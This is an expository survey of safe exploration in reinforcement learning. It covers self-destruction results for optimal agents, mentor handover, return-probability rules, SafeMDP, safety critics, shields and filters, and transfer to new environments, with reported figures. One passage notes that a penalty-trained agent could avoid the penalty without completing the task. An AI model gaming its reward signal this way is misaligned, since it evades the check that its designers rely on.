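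Once is not enough either, because in a third environment the reward comes only after the second attempt, and in another only after the thousandth. The robot has to keep trying forever. Cohen and colleagues call this the Try Everything Lemma. If each attempt destroys the robot with probability at least ε, its chance of surviving n attempts is at most

$$(1-\varepsilon)^n,$$

which shrinks to zero as n grows. With ε = 0.01, it is 4.9% after 300 attempts and 0.004% after 1,000. The proof for weakly optimal agents is almost the same, but it needs the opportunity to make up a positive share of all time steps.

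The agent can see the shaft in this example, so the theorem is not limited to hidden dangers. The agent must try the action whatever its sensors show, because there is always some possible environment in which the next attempt is rewarded. The result applies to a Thompson sampling agent, BayesExp and Inq, three algorithms that researchers had already proved asymptotically optimal. These three try everything even where the No Heaven Assumption is false.

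### What the theorem leaves open

The theorem applies only to agents with a guarantee for every computable environment, so it does not show that every learning agent destroys itself. A robot with a fixed rule against driving into shafts lacks that guarantee, because it would miss the reward in the imagined second environment. The theorem also gives no limit on how long the destruction takes, so if ε is one in a billion, a robot that the theorem does cover may wear out first.

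The theorem also does not determine which of the two outcomes will occur. Cohen and colleagues call the second one incapacitation, because a person or an autopilot that cannot reach any means of self-destruction has lost much of its normal ability. They give the example of mental hospitals, where staff know that even a pen can be dangerous. But the word is sometimes too strong, and they concede that nobody would call a chess program incapacitated because it cannot destroy itself. Similarly, a fence around every lift shaft would satisfy the theorem without harming the robot.

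An agent can also survive by deciding that more exploration isn't worth it. In one of their examples, an agent has two actions. The first always gives a reward of 0.5. The second gives 0 until some unknown time and 1 from then on, but the agent starts with a 50% belief that it will always give 0. Each step's reward counts for 10% less than the one before. At the start, a single test of the second action raises the agent's expected value from 0.5 to 0.5875. If a test at step 100 still gives 0, the chance that the action will ever give a reward falls to 1 in 103, and another test is worth at most 0.455. The agent then stops testing, so it would never discover a reward that began at step 200.

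One of the three authors recalled wondering as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. He didn't jump, but it bothered him that he could never find out and might be missing out.

### Letting a mentor explore

Cohen and colleagues propose an agent called Mentee, which leaves exploration to a mentor. At each step, Mentee calculates how much it expects to learn if the mentor chooses the actions for a while. The more it expects to learn, the more likely it is to hand over control. When it keeps control, it takes the action with the highest expected reward according to its beliefs. Only a finite amount is left to learn, so the probability of a handover falls to zero over time. They proved that Mentee's expected reward eventually at least matches the mentor's, provided that rewards beyond some fixed horizon hardly count.

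The test of Mentee used a 10-by-10 grid. Each square had a 20% chance of containing a trap that gave a reward of −30 forever, and reward dispensers were at least five moves from the start. The mentor knew where the traps were and avoided them, but otherwise moved at random. Averaged over 20 simulations, Mentee earned more reward than its mentor and more than Inq, BayesExp and Thompson sampling, which explored until they fell into traps. Mentee handed control to the mentor on about 7% of its steps.

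The mentor in this test had a map of the traps, so somebody already knew about the danger. The proof covers only the mentor's part of the work. Cohen and colleagues state that Mentee can still destroy itself when acting on its own if it generalises badly from what it has seen.

A mentor could instead watch the agent and block dangerous actions. Cohen and colleagues prefer this arrangement if the mentor can recognise dangers as they arise. They doubt that a mentor always can, since a mentor may avoid some dangerous courses of action only because they are complicated and unfamiliar. Suppose a caretaker has always walked along the wall and never stepped on the thin panel over the shaft. He can lead the robot through the room safely, but if the robot asks him whether the panel will hold, he may well say yes.

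### Going only where return is likely

Without a mentor, the agent needs some assumption that connects what it has tried with what it hasn't. It can then apply Moldovan and Abbeel's return-home rule, which requires the agent to keep at least a chosen probability of getting back if recalled. They compared this to a driver who wants to learn about snow and first drives slowly to a wide open space.

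To apply the rule, the agent needs a list of possible worlds and a probability for each. Moldovan and Abbeel showed why two simpler tests fail. The first checks only that every possible world contains some way back. If the way back is through the upper passage in one world and the lower passage in another, the agent must know which world it is in to choose the right passage. The second test uses the average of the possible worlds. If a door is permanently locked in one world and always opens in the other, on average it opens half the time. A planner that uses this average will calculate that the agent is likely to get through after a few tries, even if the door is permanently locked.

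One of their tests used a grid where every square had a height from 1 to 5. The robot could drop any distance but climb only one level, and it could see the heights of the squares next to it. In one layout, a move east had a 0.8 chance of being safe, because only one of the five possible heights of an unseen square would block the way back. A robot limited to moves that were certain to be safe did not go east, although there was much more to learn in that direction.

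They also simulated a rover on a 2-by-1-kilometre area of Mars for 15,000 steps. It moved between squares 20 metres wide and could climb slopes of at most 5 degrees. The table shows how much the rover's uncertainty about the terrain heights fell, measured as the reduction in entropy.

| Required probability of return | Reduction in entropy |
|---|---|
| 0.98 | 7,680 |
| 0.90 | 12,660 |
| 0.70 | 35,975 |
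| No requirement | 3,214 |

The unrestricted rover learned least because it soon got stuck in a crater. A rover that planned with the average world did as badly, even at a required probability of 0.98. At a required probability of 1, the rover could not explore safely.

The rover could detect the crater's dangers from a distance, because it started with height data from orbit, measured nearby heights more accurately, and had a fixed limit on the slopes it could climb. A robot on the tiled floor would have no such information. Suppose the robot's model assumes that exactly one of the 100 tiles is a panel, and the robot plans one new tile at a time with a required safety probability of 0.98. The first step has a 1% risk, so the rule allows it. Each safe step leaves fewer tiles, so the risk of the next one rises slightly. It passes 2% only after 51 tiles, when the robot stops. By then, the robot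 has had a 51% chance of falling, because the risks of separate decisions add up, as they did with the shields.

### Measuring danger before reaching it

SafeMDP, from *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes*, relies on the assumption that safety changes gradually. A place s counts as safe if some place s′ that the agent already knows to be safe satisfies

$$\ell(s')-L\,d(s,s')\ge h.$$

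Here ℓ(s′) is the lowest plausible safety value at s′, d is the distance between the two places, L is the most the value can change per metre, and h is the lowest acceptable value.

Suppose the value is the firmness of the ground. The robot measures 10, needs at least 4, and has been told that firmness changes by at most 2 per metre. Ground 3 m away then has a firmness of at least 10 − 3 × 2 = 4, so everything within 3 m is safe. If the measurement could be wrong by 1, the robot has to assume a firmness of 9, and the safe radius shrinks to 2.5 m.

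The robot can now drive to the edge of this circle and measure again. Suppose firmness actually falls by 1 per metre in the direction it takes, and the measurements are exact. After 3 m the robot measures 7, which means another 1.5 m is safe. At the end of that stretch it measures 5.5, which means another 0.75 m is safe. Each step is half as long as the one before, so the total distance approaches 6 m, where firmness falls to 4. The robot gets ever closer to soft ground that was on no map, without driving onto it.

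A hidden cliff breaks the assumption. If the ground is firm right up to an edge 1 m away, the robot still reads 10, clears a radius of 3 m and drives over it. A larger L would allow for sudden drops, but covering a fall from 10 to −50 within a metre would require an L of 60. A reading of 10 would then clear only 10 cm, so a robot that moves a metre at a time could not go anywhere. Turchetta and colleagues, who developed SafeMDP, acknowledged that an agent with no prior knowledge of how safety varies cannot ensure that every state it visits is safe.

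SafeMDP also requires a safe route to each new place and a safe route back. It considers the places that qualify and whose measurement could enlarge the safe area, and goes to the one it is most uncertain about. Turchetta and colleagues proved that, with high probability over the whole run, the agent never enters an unsafe state and eventually explores everything it can reach safely, up to a chosen accuracy. The proof assumes that each action has a single known result.

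### The rover at the crater

Turchetta and colleagues tested SafeMDP on a 120-by-70-metre area of real Mars terrain. A simulated rover moved one metre at a time. It would fail on upward slopes above 30 degrees, so they set the safety limit at 25 degrees to leave a margin. The rover started on fairly flat ground. One corner of the area had a hill too steep to climb, and another had a crater the rover could not leave. Each method ran for 525 iterations or until the rover attempted an unsafe action.

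| Method | What happened |
|---|---|
| SafeMDP | Explored over 80% of the safely reachable area without an unsafe action |
| No preference for places that could enlarge the safe area | Stayed safe but explored only a small part |
| No requirement for a way back | Quickly got stuck without a safe path to its next target |
| No safety limit | Crossed the crater's edge and attempted an unsafe action |
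| Random actions | Attempted an unsafe action after some exploration |

The comparison is good evidence for using both requirements, since the rover failed when either one was removed. It is weaker evidence for the proof, because the rover did not follow the proven version of the algorithm. Turchetta and colleagues decided what was safe from the statistical model's confidence intervals alone, used narrower intervals than the theorem requires, and aimed for safety at each iteration instead of over the whole run. They made these changes because the proven settings lead to very cautious behaviour. They also had to tune the model's assumptions about the terrain, including how far apart two points can be and still have related heights. A designer who has never seen the terrain could get those assumptions wrong.

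Terrain can also change after the agent has measured it. Wachi, Kajino and Munawar's *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes with Time-Variant Safety* (2018) extended the approach to safety values that vary over time. The safe area can then shrink around the agent until no safe action is left, so their algorithm plans to keep as many states safe as possible in the worst case. They tested it in two simulations, one with real lunar terrain.

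### Noticing a change in the robot's own movement

Some robots cannot measure danger directly, but they can observe the effects of their actions. In *Efficient and Safe Exploration in Deterministic Markov Decision Processes*, Bıyık, Margoliash and colleagues (2019) assumed that similar actions in similar states lead to similar results. They counted a state as safe if the agent can prove that it could return from there to where it started.

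In one simulation, a robot jumps along a line. The ground is dry within 3 units of the centre. Beyond that, mud shortens the robot's jumps more the farther out it is, and past 9 units the robot cannot move. The robot starts without a model of its jumps or any way to detect mud, but the designer has told it that the same jump made from two points 1 unit apart will land at points at most 3 units apart.

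Suppose the robot stands at 3 and jumps 3 units back, landing at 0. If it made the same jump from 4, it would land within 3 units of 0, which is still on dry ground. The robot therefore knows that 4 is safe before it goes there. As it moves outwards, its jumps get shorter, and it learns about the mud while it can still get out. In the simulation, robots that jumped at random got stuck after only a few actions, whereas the restricted robot kept enlarging its safe area.

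Bıyık and colleagues tested their method only in two one-dimensional worlds. It needs correct limits on how quickly results can change and a world without randomness, and the number of states to explore grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. It would also fail on the tile over the lift shaft, because stepping onto that tile ends very differently from stepping onto the one beside it.

### Estimating harm from experience

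When small harms are tolerable, an agent can learn to predict harm from its own mistakes. A safety critic is a learned function that estimates the future cost of taking an action in a given state. *PROSH* (Hamel-De le Court, Ohlmann and Belardinelli, 2025) uses one to build a shield for agents that have no model of their environment. The algorithm, ProSh, works with the expected costs of a constrained Markov decision process.

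The agent starts each episode with a risk budget, the expected cost it may still incur. A backup critic estimates the cost of each action if the agent behaves as safely as possible afterwards. The backup action is the one with the lowest estimate. If the agent's intended actions have an average cost above the budget, the shield mixes in the backup action just often enough to bring the average down to the budget.

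Suppose the remaining budget is 3 (ignoring discounting) and the agent's policy selects a shortcut. The backup critic estimates a cost of 5 for the shortcut and 1 for the backup action. The shield then has the agent take each with probability one half, for an average cost of 3. If the budget were below 1, the agent would take only the backup action. Like any limit on expected cost, this method is better suited to minor damage, such as scratches and dents, than to the loss of the robot.

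The guarantee depends on the critic. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues proved a bound on the expected discounted cost, which appears in slightly different forms in the paper. The main theorem gives

$$\text{expected cost}\;\le\;x_0+\frac{2\Delta}{1-\gamma_c},$$

where x₀ is the starting budget, γ_c is the discount factor for costs, and Δ is the critic's largest error for any action in any state. With the value of γ_c used in the experiments, 0.995, the last term is 400Δ. An error of 0.01 could therefore add 4 to the cost, and an error of 0.025 could add 10. The noise that the agent adds to its actions in order to explore loosens the bound further.

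If the cost per step is at most 1, the discounted total cannot exceed 200, so the bound is uninformative once the error reaches 0.5. A single untried fatal action can cause such an error. If falling down the shaft has a cost of 1 and the critic predicts 0, the error Δ is at least 1, however accurate the critic is everywhere else.

Hamel-De le Court and colleagues list conditions under which the error shrinks to zero. In the simplest case, where the critic stores a separate estimate for each state and action, the condition is "sufficient exploration". In the standard proof, this means taking every action in every state repeatedly, including the fatal ones. An agent that met this condition would be as certain to destroy itself as an asymptotically optimal agent.

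### ProSh's violations during training

The experiments covered six simulated tasks, with three runs of a million steps each. The robot incurred a cost of 1 for each step above a speed limit in two tasks, and for touching a hazard or leaving the permitted area in the other four. The table summarises the paper's description of ProSh's average cost during training.

| Task | Cost limit | ProSh during training |
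|---|---|---|
| Half Cheetah (running) | 10 | Below the limit throughout |
| Hopper (hopping) | 10 | Below the limit throughout |
| Point robot, following a circle | 10 | Below the limit after a few steps |
| Car, following a circle | 10 | Below the limit after a few steps |
| Point robot, reaching a goal | 5 | Below the limit on average, but still rated unsafe |
| Car, reaching a goal | 5 | Over the limit only if the spread between runs is included |

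ProSh was safer than most of the five methods it was compared with. The exception was PPO-Saute, which includes the remaining safety budget in the state. PPO-Saute stayed safe in both goal tasks, which ProSh did not fully manage, but it earned very little reward in them. In the hopping task, PPO-Saute was safe and earned the highest reward.

Hamel-De le Court and colleagues call ProSh's best results "absolute safety", but this means only that the average cost stayed below the limit. With a limit of 10, an agent could commit several violations in every episode and still qualify. The paper plots the results as curves and doesn't count the violations. The critic could learn from those violations because none of them destroyed the robot.

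### Where else examples of harm can come from

If even one violation is unacceptable, the critic has to learn from harm that happened elsewhere. One source is a record of earlier accidents. If one robot falls through the panel and somebody logs the location, every other robot in the building can avoid it. But such a record covers only accidents that have already happened. It usually contains few serious ones, and a destroyed robot may leave no usable data about its last moments.

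In a simulator, the agent can crash as often as necessary. The cart and the drone learned to recover this way before they tried to reach any goals. But a simulator contains only the dangers that somebody programmed, so a critic trained in a simulation that omits the panel will rate that tile as ordinary floor.

People can also label states as dangerous before anyone gets hurt, but they can label only the dangers they recognise. Asking a mentor to block actions had the same limitation. A correct label helps only if the agent can tell which state it applies to. If the critic's only input is a camera image of the floor, a label on the panel will either have no effect or make the critic rate all 100 tiles as dangerous, so the critic also needs the robot's position.

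## How much reward and learning time do the restrictions cost?

A safety critic that rates all 100 floor tiles as dangerous keeps a robot safe but stops it from doing any work. Most restrictions hurt performance far less than this, and some help the agent learn faster. Four effects determine how a restriction changes reward and learning time. A restriction can forbid the best policy. It can keep the agent away from states where it would have learned something useful. When a shield replaces an action, the learner may attribute the result to the action it originally proposed. Finally, a restriction can save time by preventing failures, such as falling into a pit, that end episodes early.

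### A safe shortcut that the shield blocks

On the grid with the pit, the short route along the middle row earns 4 points and the longer one along the top row earns 2. Suppose the floor isn't slippery, so both routes are safe, but the designer knows only that 100 recorded moves on the same kind of floor included no slides. From this record, the designer can be 95% confident that the chance of a slide towards the pit is at most about 3% per move.

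A shield that assumes this worst case, with a risk tolerance of 1%, blocks the robot from entering the squares above the pit. From the top row, it would take two consecutive slides for the robot to fall in. The estimated risk of that is 0.03 × 0.03, or 0.09%, so the shield allows the longer route.

The robot therefore loses 2 of its 4 points on every trip without becoming any safer. About 300 moves elsewhere on the same kind of floor without a slide would bring the estimate just below 1% and allow the shorter route. The robust shields of Hamel-De le Court and colleagues earned low returns for the same reason when sample sizes were small.

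An agent can also lose reward by staying where it is already safe. The simulated quadrotor that kept turning in a circle never hit a wall, but it learned nothing more about the room.

### When the best policy stays within reach

Q-learning is guaranteed to find the right values only if the agent keeps trying every action in every state and its updates shrink at a suitable rate. A shield that always blocks the same action in the same state breaks the first condition. *Constrained Exploration in Reinforcement Learning with Optimality Preservation* (Chen, 2023) studied rules that may forbid or allow an action in the same state, depending on how the agent got there.

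Let 𝓛 be the set of all action sequences that the rule permits. Chen proved that the agent can still try everything if and only if, for every state s other than a goal and every action a,

$$\text{there is a sequence } l\in\mathcal L \text{ that leads to } s,\ \text{with } la\in\mathcal L.$$

Here la is the sequence l followed by the action a. In words, at least one permitted route to each state must leave each action open.

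Chen gave two examples on a four-by-four grid, where the agent starts in the top left corner and has to reach the bottom right. In the first, the agent may never move right twice in a row. It cannot move right from the second square of the top row if it entered from the left, but it can if it got there by going down, right and up. The rule meets the condition because every action in every square is allowed after some route. In the second example, the agent may move right only immediately after moving down. This rule fails the condition because no downward move ends in the top row, so the agent can never move right there.

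Yet the second rule need not reduce the agent's reward. If every move carries the same penalty, the agent can alternate between down and right and still reach the goal in six moves, the minimum. Chen's condition guarantees that the agent can learn the value of every action, including those it never needs. A rule against stepping into the pit also fails the condition, because it blocks that step whatever route the robot took. To meet the condition, the robot would have to try the fatal action.

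A weaker condition is enough to preserve the reward. For at least one optimal policy, the shield must permit every action the policy takes in the states it visits, and the agent must keep trying all permitted actions in the states it can reach. The best policy under the restriction is then as good as the best policy without it. The rule against the pit meets this condition, but the shield that closes the middle row does not.

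Both conditions are hard to check in advance. The designer would have to know an optimal policy to check the weaker one. Chen's test requires a known environment in which each action has a single result, although a designer can enforce the rule without that knowledge. Chen's method restricts the agent's actions only during learning, so the learned policy may break the rule, for instance by moving right twice, unless the restriction stays in place after learning.

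### Masking, replacement and projection on the same task

*Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues, 2022) compares three ways of restricting an agent to safe actions: masking and replacement, both described earlier, and projection. Projection substitutes the safe action closest to the one the agent proposed, as the barrier-function filter does.

In the main task, a simulated quadrotor that could move only in a vertical plane had to hover at a fixed point despite random disturbances. All three methods used the same set of safe states, which the researchers calculated from the quadrotor's dynamics and the largest disturbance it could meet. The comparison therefore isolates the effect of how each method changes actions.

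Krasowski and colleagues trained five learning algorithms with ten random seeds each, then tested the finished policies in 30 episodes. The table covers PPO with continuous actions, PPO with a fixed list of actions, and TD3, which learns to estimate the value of continuous actions. The rewards are negative, so values closer to zero are better. The percentage is the violation rate for the unrestricted agents, but for replacement and projection it is the share of steps on which the method changed the action.

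| Learning algorithm | Unrestricted | Replacement with a random safe action | Projection | Masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, continuous actions | −0.86 / 94% | −0.39 / 23% | −0.31 / 47% | −0.43 |
| PPO, fixed list of actions | −0.11 / 0% | −0.13 / 2% | −0.34 / 46% | −0.25 |
| TD3 | −0.90 / 95% | −0.19 / 12% | −0.25 / 26% | −0.16 |

No restricted agent committed a violation. Averaged over all five algorithms, reward was higher with replacement than with projection or masking, but replacement gave the highest reward in only one of these three rows. Results also varied a good deal between runs. For PPO with a fixed list of actions, the mean reward with replacement was −0.13 and the standard deviation was 0.16.

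In two of the rows, every restricted agent earned far more reward than the unrestricted one, partly because safety and reward rarely conflict in this task. A quadrotor does its task and stays within its limits by hovering near its target. Krasowski and colleagues gave the example of a car, which reaches its destination sooner if it drives faster but then has more trouble avoiding collisions. A task like that would be a harder test of how much reward an agent loses by staying safe.

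The other row is a better guide to how much the restrictions may reduce reward. With a fixed list of actions, unrestricted PPO had no violations in the tests and scored higher than all three restricted versions. But Krasowski and colleagues reported that the unrestricted agents violated the limits during training, and on a real quadrotor those violations could have ended the experiment.

Projection probably did poorly because it moves an unsafe action only to the edge of the safe range. Few safe actions may then be left at the next step, so one correction tends to lead to another. Small numerical errors can also leave the optimisation without a solution, and the system then needs a fallback controller. To mask continuous actions, Krasowski and colleagues had to approximate the safe actions by a box centred on the middle of the full range, which can exclude some of them.

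The restricted agents earned more reward than the unrestricted ones at the start of training and converged about as fast or faster. One likely reason is that they had fewer actions to choose from. Krasowski and colleagues noted that the opposite can also happen, since an agent that tries unsafe actions may learn more about how its environment works.

### Which action gets the credit

Besides crediting or penalising the agent's proposal, Krasowski and colleagues tested two other ways of recording a replaced action. The table shows all four for a robot whose shield has replaced "down" with "right", at a cost of 1 point for the move:

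| What the learner records | Entry |
|---|---|
| The proposal | "Down" earned −1 |
| The proposal with a penalty | "Down" earned −1 minus a penalty |
| The action carried out | "Right" earned −1 |
| Both | The second and third entries together |

The third entry looks the most accurate, because "right" is what the robot actually did. It suits off-policy algorithms, which can learn from actions that another policy chose. PPO is an on-policy algorithm, meaning that it is designed to learn from data generated by its own current policy, and an action chosen by the shield doesn't meet that condition.

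The quadrotor results show how much this matters. The table gives the reward under replacement, then the share of steps on which the shield intervened.

| Learning algorithm | Proposal | Proposal with a penalty | Action carried out |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, continuous actions | −0.39 / 23% | −0.28 / 10% | −0.43 / 86% |
| PPO, fixed list of actions | −0.13 / 2% | −0.11 / 0% | −0.42 / 82% |
| TD3 (off-policy) | −0.19 / 12% | −0.21 / 13% | −0.18 / 7% |

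When PPO recorded the action that was carried out, the shield ended up choosing more than four out of five actions. The agent received no direct signal that its proposals were bad, so training did little to discourage them. TD3 did slightly better with this way of recording actions than with the others.

A penalty worked best overall, and a constant one was enough. With a constant penalty, PPO choosing from a fixed list of actions matched the reward of the unrestricted agent and almost never needed the shield. So the loss of reward in the first comparison was avoidable without giving up safety, and part of it came from how the agent learned. Krasowski and colleagues warned that a penalty may need careful tuning in other tasks and could fail altogether if the agent finds a way to avoid it without completing the task.

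### Training with the filter switched on

A designer can also train the agent without a filter and add one afterwards. Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig (2024), in *Safety Filtering While Training*, tested whether using the filter from the start is better. They used PPO to train a simulated Crazyflie, a small quadrotor, to fly a figure of eight. The filter predicted 20 steps ahead and made the smallest correction that would let the drone reach a region known to be safe.

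The safety limits themselves reduced the reward available in this task. The drone could earn up to 1 point for each of 250 steps by staying close to the figure, but the position limits were 5% tighter than the figure, so no safe policy could earn all 250 points, even with a better filter.

Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues made three changes to training. The filter corrected the agent's actions, the agent received a penalty that grew with the square of each correction, and every episode began in a state from which the filter could find a safe way to continue. They compared agents trained this way with agents trained without the filter, some of which received a fixed penalty for each violation. In the main tests, all the agents flew with the filter on.

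| Training | Training steps that violated a limit | Return of the best agent trained with the filter, by comparison |
|---|---|---|
| No filter, no penalty | 82.8% | 7.3% higher |
| No filter, best penalty for violations | 67.0% | 2.0% higher |
| Filter with all three changes | 0.22% | – |

The gain in return was small, and a simple penalty could provide most of it. The filter had a much larger effect on violations during training. The filtered agents still committed a few because the researchers had softened the filter's limits so that it would always find a solution. No agent violated the limits in the final tests while the filter was on.

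Agents trained without the filter did worse once it was added because they had learned to fly a drone that responded differently. The filter kept having to correct their actions, which produced jerky flight known as chattering. Training with the filter cut the rate of change in motor commands by up to 75% compared with training without a filter or penalty. But the agents trained with the filter came to rely on it, and all of them violated the limits when the researchers switched it off for testing.

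The filter saves training steps but not always computing time. An agent with all three changes took about five times as long to compute each training step as an agent with standard training. It passed a return of 200 in 40% as many steps, which took about twice as much computing time. But it reached 80% of its final return in a tenth of the steps, which took about half the computing time. In a more detailed simulator, where every step is slow anyway, agents without the filter ran only 13% faster. On a real drone, the number of flights would usually matter more than the computing time.

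Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues also tested the policies on a real Crazyflie after training them in simulation. Over five flights per policy, training with the filter raised the return by up to 20% compared with training without a filter or penalty, but by at most 1.5% compared with training where the policy was penalized for its violations. As in simulation, the penalty accounts for most of the improvement.

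### Episodes that no longer end early

An untrained robot that moves at random beside the pit lasts four steps on average. If every fall ends the episode, the robot learns little about the second half of the route. A shield lets it keep going, which probably also helped the restricted agents on the slippery bridge learn faster than ordinary Q-learning.

The drone experiment measured a different effect, because its training episodes continued after a violation. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues had tried ending episodes at the first violation, but the agents without a filter then failed to converge. If they had kept that rule, the filter would have looked far more valuable. The gain they reported must have other causes, such as safer starting states and practice in flying with the filter.

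The saving therefore depends on what happens after a failure in the experiment. If a simulator returns the robot to the start after each fall, 100 falls use up 100 short episodes. If it lets the robot carry on, they take almost no training time. A real robot that falls into a pit may need weeks of repairs, which neither kind of simulation includes.

### Choosing among safe actions

Replacing an unsafe action with "stop" is safe if the danger stays in front of the robot, but can leave the robot stuck forever. Jin, Krasowski and Vanneaux (2025), in *Predictive Safety Shield for Dyna-Q Reinforcement Learning*, describe a shield that predicts where each safe action would lead. Dyna-Q is a form of Q-learning in which the agent also practises in a model of its environment.

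The shield checks whether the agent's usual policy would stay safe over a short horizon. If it would not, the shield makes a temporary copy of the estimated values for nearby states. The agent then practises in the model from those states, with every unsafe action replaced, and updates the copy. It picks the action with the highest new value, apart from an occasional random choice, and a final check makes sure the action is safe. The calculation starts again at the next step if necessary.

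Jin and colleagues trained an agent without a shield in two small grids, then changed the grids and added shields. New obstacles blocked the learned route in the first grid, and a gate on the route in the second stayed closed until the third step. The plain shield replaced every unsafe action with "stop". The table gives the computing time per step and the length of the agent's path divided by the shortest possible one, averaged over six starting squares in each grid.

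| Method | New obstacles: path | New obstacles: time | Closed gate: path | Closed gate: time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain shield | Never arrived | – | 1.000 | 0.747 s |
| Predictive shield, horizon 0 | Never arrived | – | 1.073 | 0.862 s |
| Predictive shield, horizon 1 | 1.062 | 1.150 s | 1.058 | 0.936 s |
| Predictive shield, horizon 2 | 1.046 | 1.764 s | 1.050 | 0.965 s |
| Agent retrained in the new grid | 1.000 | 0.718 s | 1.354 | 0.729 s |

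With a horizon of at least 1, the predictive shield found a way round the new obstacles by a path only about 5% longer than the shortest one. The plain shield did better at the gate because waiting happened to be the right decision. Jin and colleagues pointed out that if the gate had stayed closed until step 7 or later, the agent should have gone round, but the plain shield would have kept it waiting.

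A shield can find the best safe policy if its model is complete, its horizon covers every state the agent can reach, the environment does not change while the agent is acting, and the practice in the model uses suitable settings. With a shorter horizon, the agent may go round in a loop, so it sometimes takes a random safe action. These random actions account for some of the extra path length in the table.

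The tests covered only two grids of at most 49 squares, and the comparison favoured the predictive shield because always stopping is a crude fallback. Jin and colleagues did not test Alshiekh and colleagues' ranked lists of actions, which need much less computation.

### Why the costs are hard to compare

Suppose a drone leaves its permitted area once during a flight of 250 steps and stays outside for 10 steps. Researchers could report this as 1 violation, 10 violations, 4% of steps unsafe, or 1 failed episode out of 1. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues reported the share of training steps that were unsafe, while Mitta and colleagues counted failed episodes on the slippery bridge. Converting one measure into the other requires the original records.

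Reward figures have a similar problem when they include penalties for unsafe behavior. The *Pac-Man* scores of Jansen et al. include the penalty for being caught, so a shield can raise the score without helping the player collect any more dots. Krasowski et al. and Pizarro Bejarano et al. excluded penalties for unsafe actions from their reported rewards, which makes it easier to see how the restriction affected performance on the task itself.

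Restricted agents also have more information than the agents they are compared with. In the quadrotor benchmark, the three restricted versions used the same set of safe states, derived from a model of the quadrotor, and the unrestricted agent did not have this set. Its low scores therefore reflect the lack of both the information and a method for using it. To separate the two effects, researchers have to give the baseline the same information, as Kaypak and colleagues did when they gave a simpler planner the same scanner labels as PECTS.

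Gathering the knowledge also takes time and carries some risk, which published comparisons often leave out. The drone's filter needed an upper bound on its model's error. To find it, Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues started the simulated drone in random states, gave it random commands and measured the model's prediction errors. For the real drone, they fitted the filter's model to data from flights without the filter. The 0.22% of training steps that violated a limit does not include anything that went wrong while they collected such data.

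## Do the restrictions still hold in an environment the agent has not seen?

A safety filter fitted to flight data from one drone may wrongly predict how a heavier drone will fly, or how the same drone will fly in a draughty room. Every restriction depends in some way on the environment where it was built or trained. Another environment is unfamiliar if its layout, physics, sensor behaviour or dangers differ from the original's.

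The grid with the pit can change in all four ways. The pit can move. The floor can become slippery, so that the same action has a different effect. Dust can cover the robot's floor sensor and make it report solid floor where there is none. Somebody can leave a live cable on the floor, a danger neither the map nor the sensor was meant to cover. A shield built from a map fails as soon as the pit moves, whereas a robot with a working floor sensor can avoid the pit wherever it is. The table compares the main types of restriction, assuming nobody updates them.

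| Restriction | New layout | Changed physics | Changed sensor behaviour | New kind of danger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shield built from a map and a model | Fails where the map is wrong | Holds only within the range the model allows | Fails if the agent misjudges its position | Fails |
| Known safe policy | Fails if its route is no longer safe | Fails if it was safe only under the old physics | Fails if it relies on the sensor | Fails unless its route happens to avoid the danger |
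| Proximal sensing with bounds on the agent's motion | Holds | Holds only within the bounds | Fails if the warning comes late or not at all | Fails if the sensor cannot detect it |
| Barrier function built from scans | Holds if the function is valid for the new scans | Fails if the robot brakes less well than assumed | Fails if obstacles appear too far away | Fails if scans do not show it |
| Learned classifier or safety critic | Depends on how similar the new layout is | Fails if familiar states have become more dangerous | Fails if familiar states produce different readings | Fails until it has learned from examples |

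These entries follow from how each restriction works. Most of the experiments test only the effects of a new layout or changed physics.

### Moving a classifier to new grids

A classifier trained to recognise dangerous states can carry over to a new layout if its inputs do not depend on the layout. Entezami, Sahebdel and Gupta (2024), in *A Safe Exploration Strategy for Model-free Task Adaptation in Safety-constrained Grid Environments*, trained such a classifier in a 10-by-10 grid where one obstacle moved up and down. They let an agent collide with the obstacle freely for 4,000 episodes and marked the states that occurred within two steps before a collision. The classifier learned to recognise these states from the direction the agent faced, the direction the obstacle was moving and the distance between them. None of these inputs depends on the size of the grid or the position of the goal.

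They then created three random 15-by-15 grids, each with a moving obstacle and five blocked squares. In each grid, a new agent learned to reach a goal. When the classifier signaled danger, a hand-written policy took over. It waited if the obstacle was approaching, or moved the agent out of the obstacle's path. The table gives averages over 20 runs of 2,000 episodes. All agents explored at random on 20% of the steps they controlled themselves. SARSA is similar to Q-learning, but it accounts for the agent's own exploratory actions when it estimates returns.

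| Algorithm and grid | Collisions, unrestricted | Collisions, with classifier | Goals reached, unrestricted | Goals reached, with classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning, grid 1 | 28.7% | 6.2% | 67.9% | 86.0% |
| Q-learning, grid 2 | 14.8% | 3.2% | 84.9% | 96.5% |
| Q-learning, grid 3 | 12.9% | 4.8% | 87.0% | 95.0% |
| SARSA, grid 1 | 17.0% | 1.1% | 77.2% | 89.2% |
| SARSA, grid 2 | 10.1% | 0.9% | 89.5% | 98.7% |
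| SARSA, grid 3 | 9.2% | 2.7% | 90.6% | 97.2% |

The classifier reduced collisions by 63% to 94%, but even at the lowest collision rate, the agent collided about 18 times per run. Entezami and colleagues reported that the classifier was 92% accurate and acknowledged that such a classifier will always make some errors. The test was also fairly easy, since the obstacle moved up and down in every grid, as it had in training. Part of the benefit may come from waiting, which only the hand-written policy could do.

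### Learning from images of lava

Choosing three suitable measurements by hand is harder when the agent's only input is an image. *Enhance Exploration in Safe Reinforcement Learning with Contrastive Representation Learning* (Doan, Le and Ta, 2025) tested a method that learns from images of small grids in which the agent must pass one, two or three lines of lava.

The starting point was an existing method that combines action values learned in earlier grids of the same type. In 95% of cases, it blocks an action whose value is below the average for the current state. But almost every state has some action that is below average. Suppose turning left, turning right and moving forward have values of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7 on open floor. The average is 0.8, so the method blocks moving forward, although there is no lava nearby. In the tests, an agent under this restriction stayed near the start and earned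 no reward.

Doan and colleagues therefore added a check on the state that runs before the check on the action. A neural network compresses each image into 50 numbers. They trained it to give similar numbers to images of states beside lava, and very different numbers to images of safe states. While exploring, the agent stores the numbers for states where a move went badly. It applies the old restriction only when its current state resembles one of those states.

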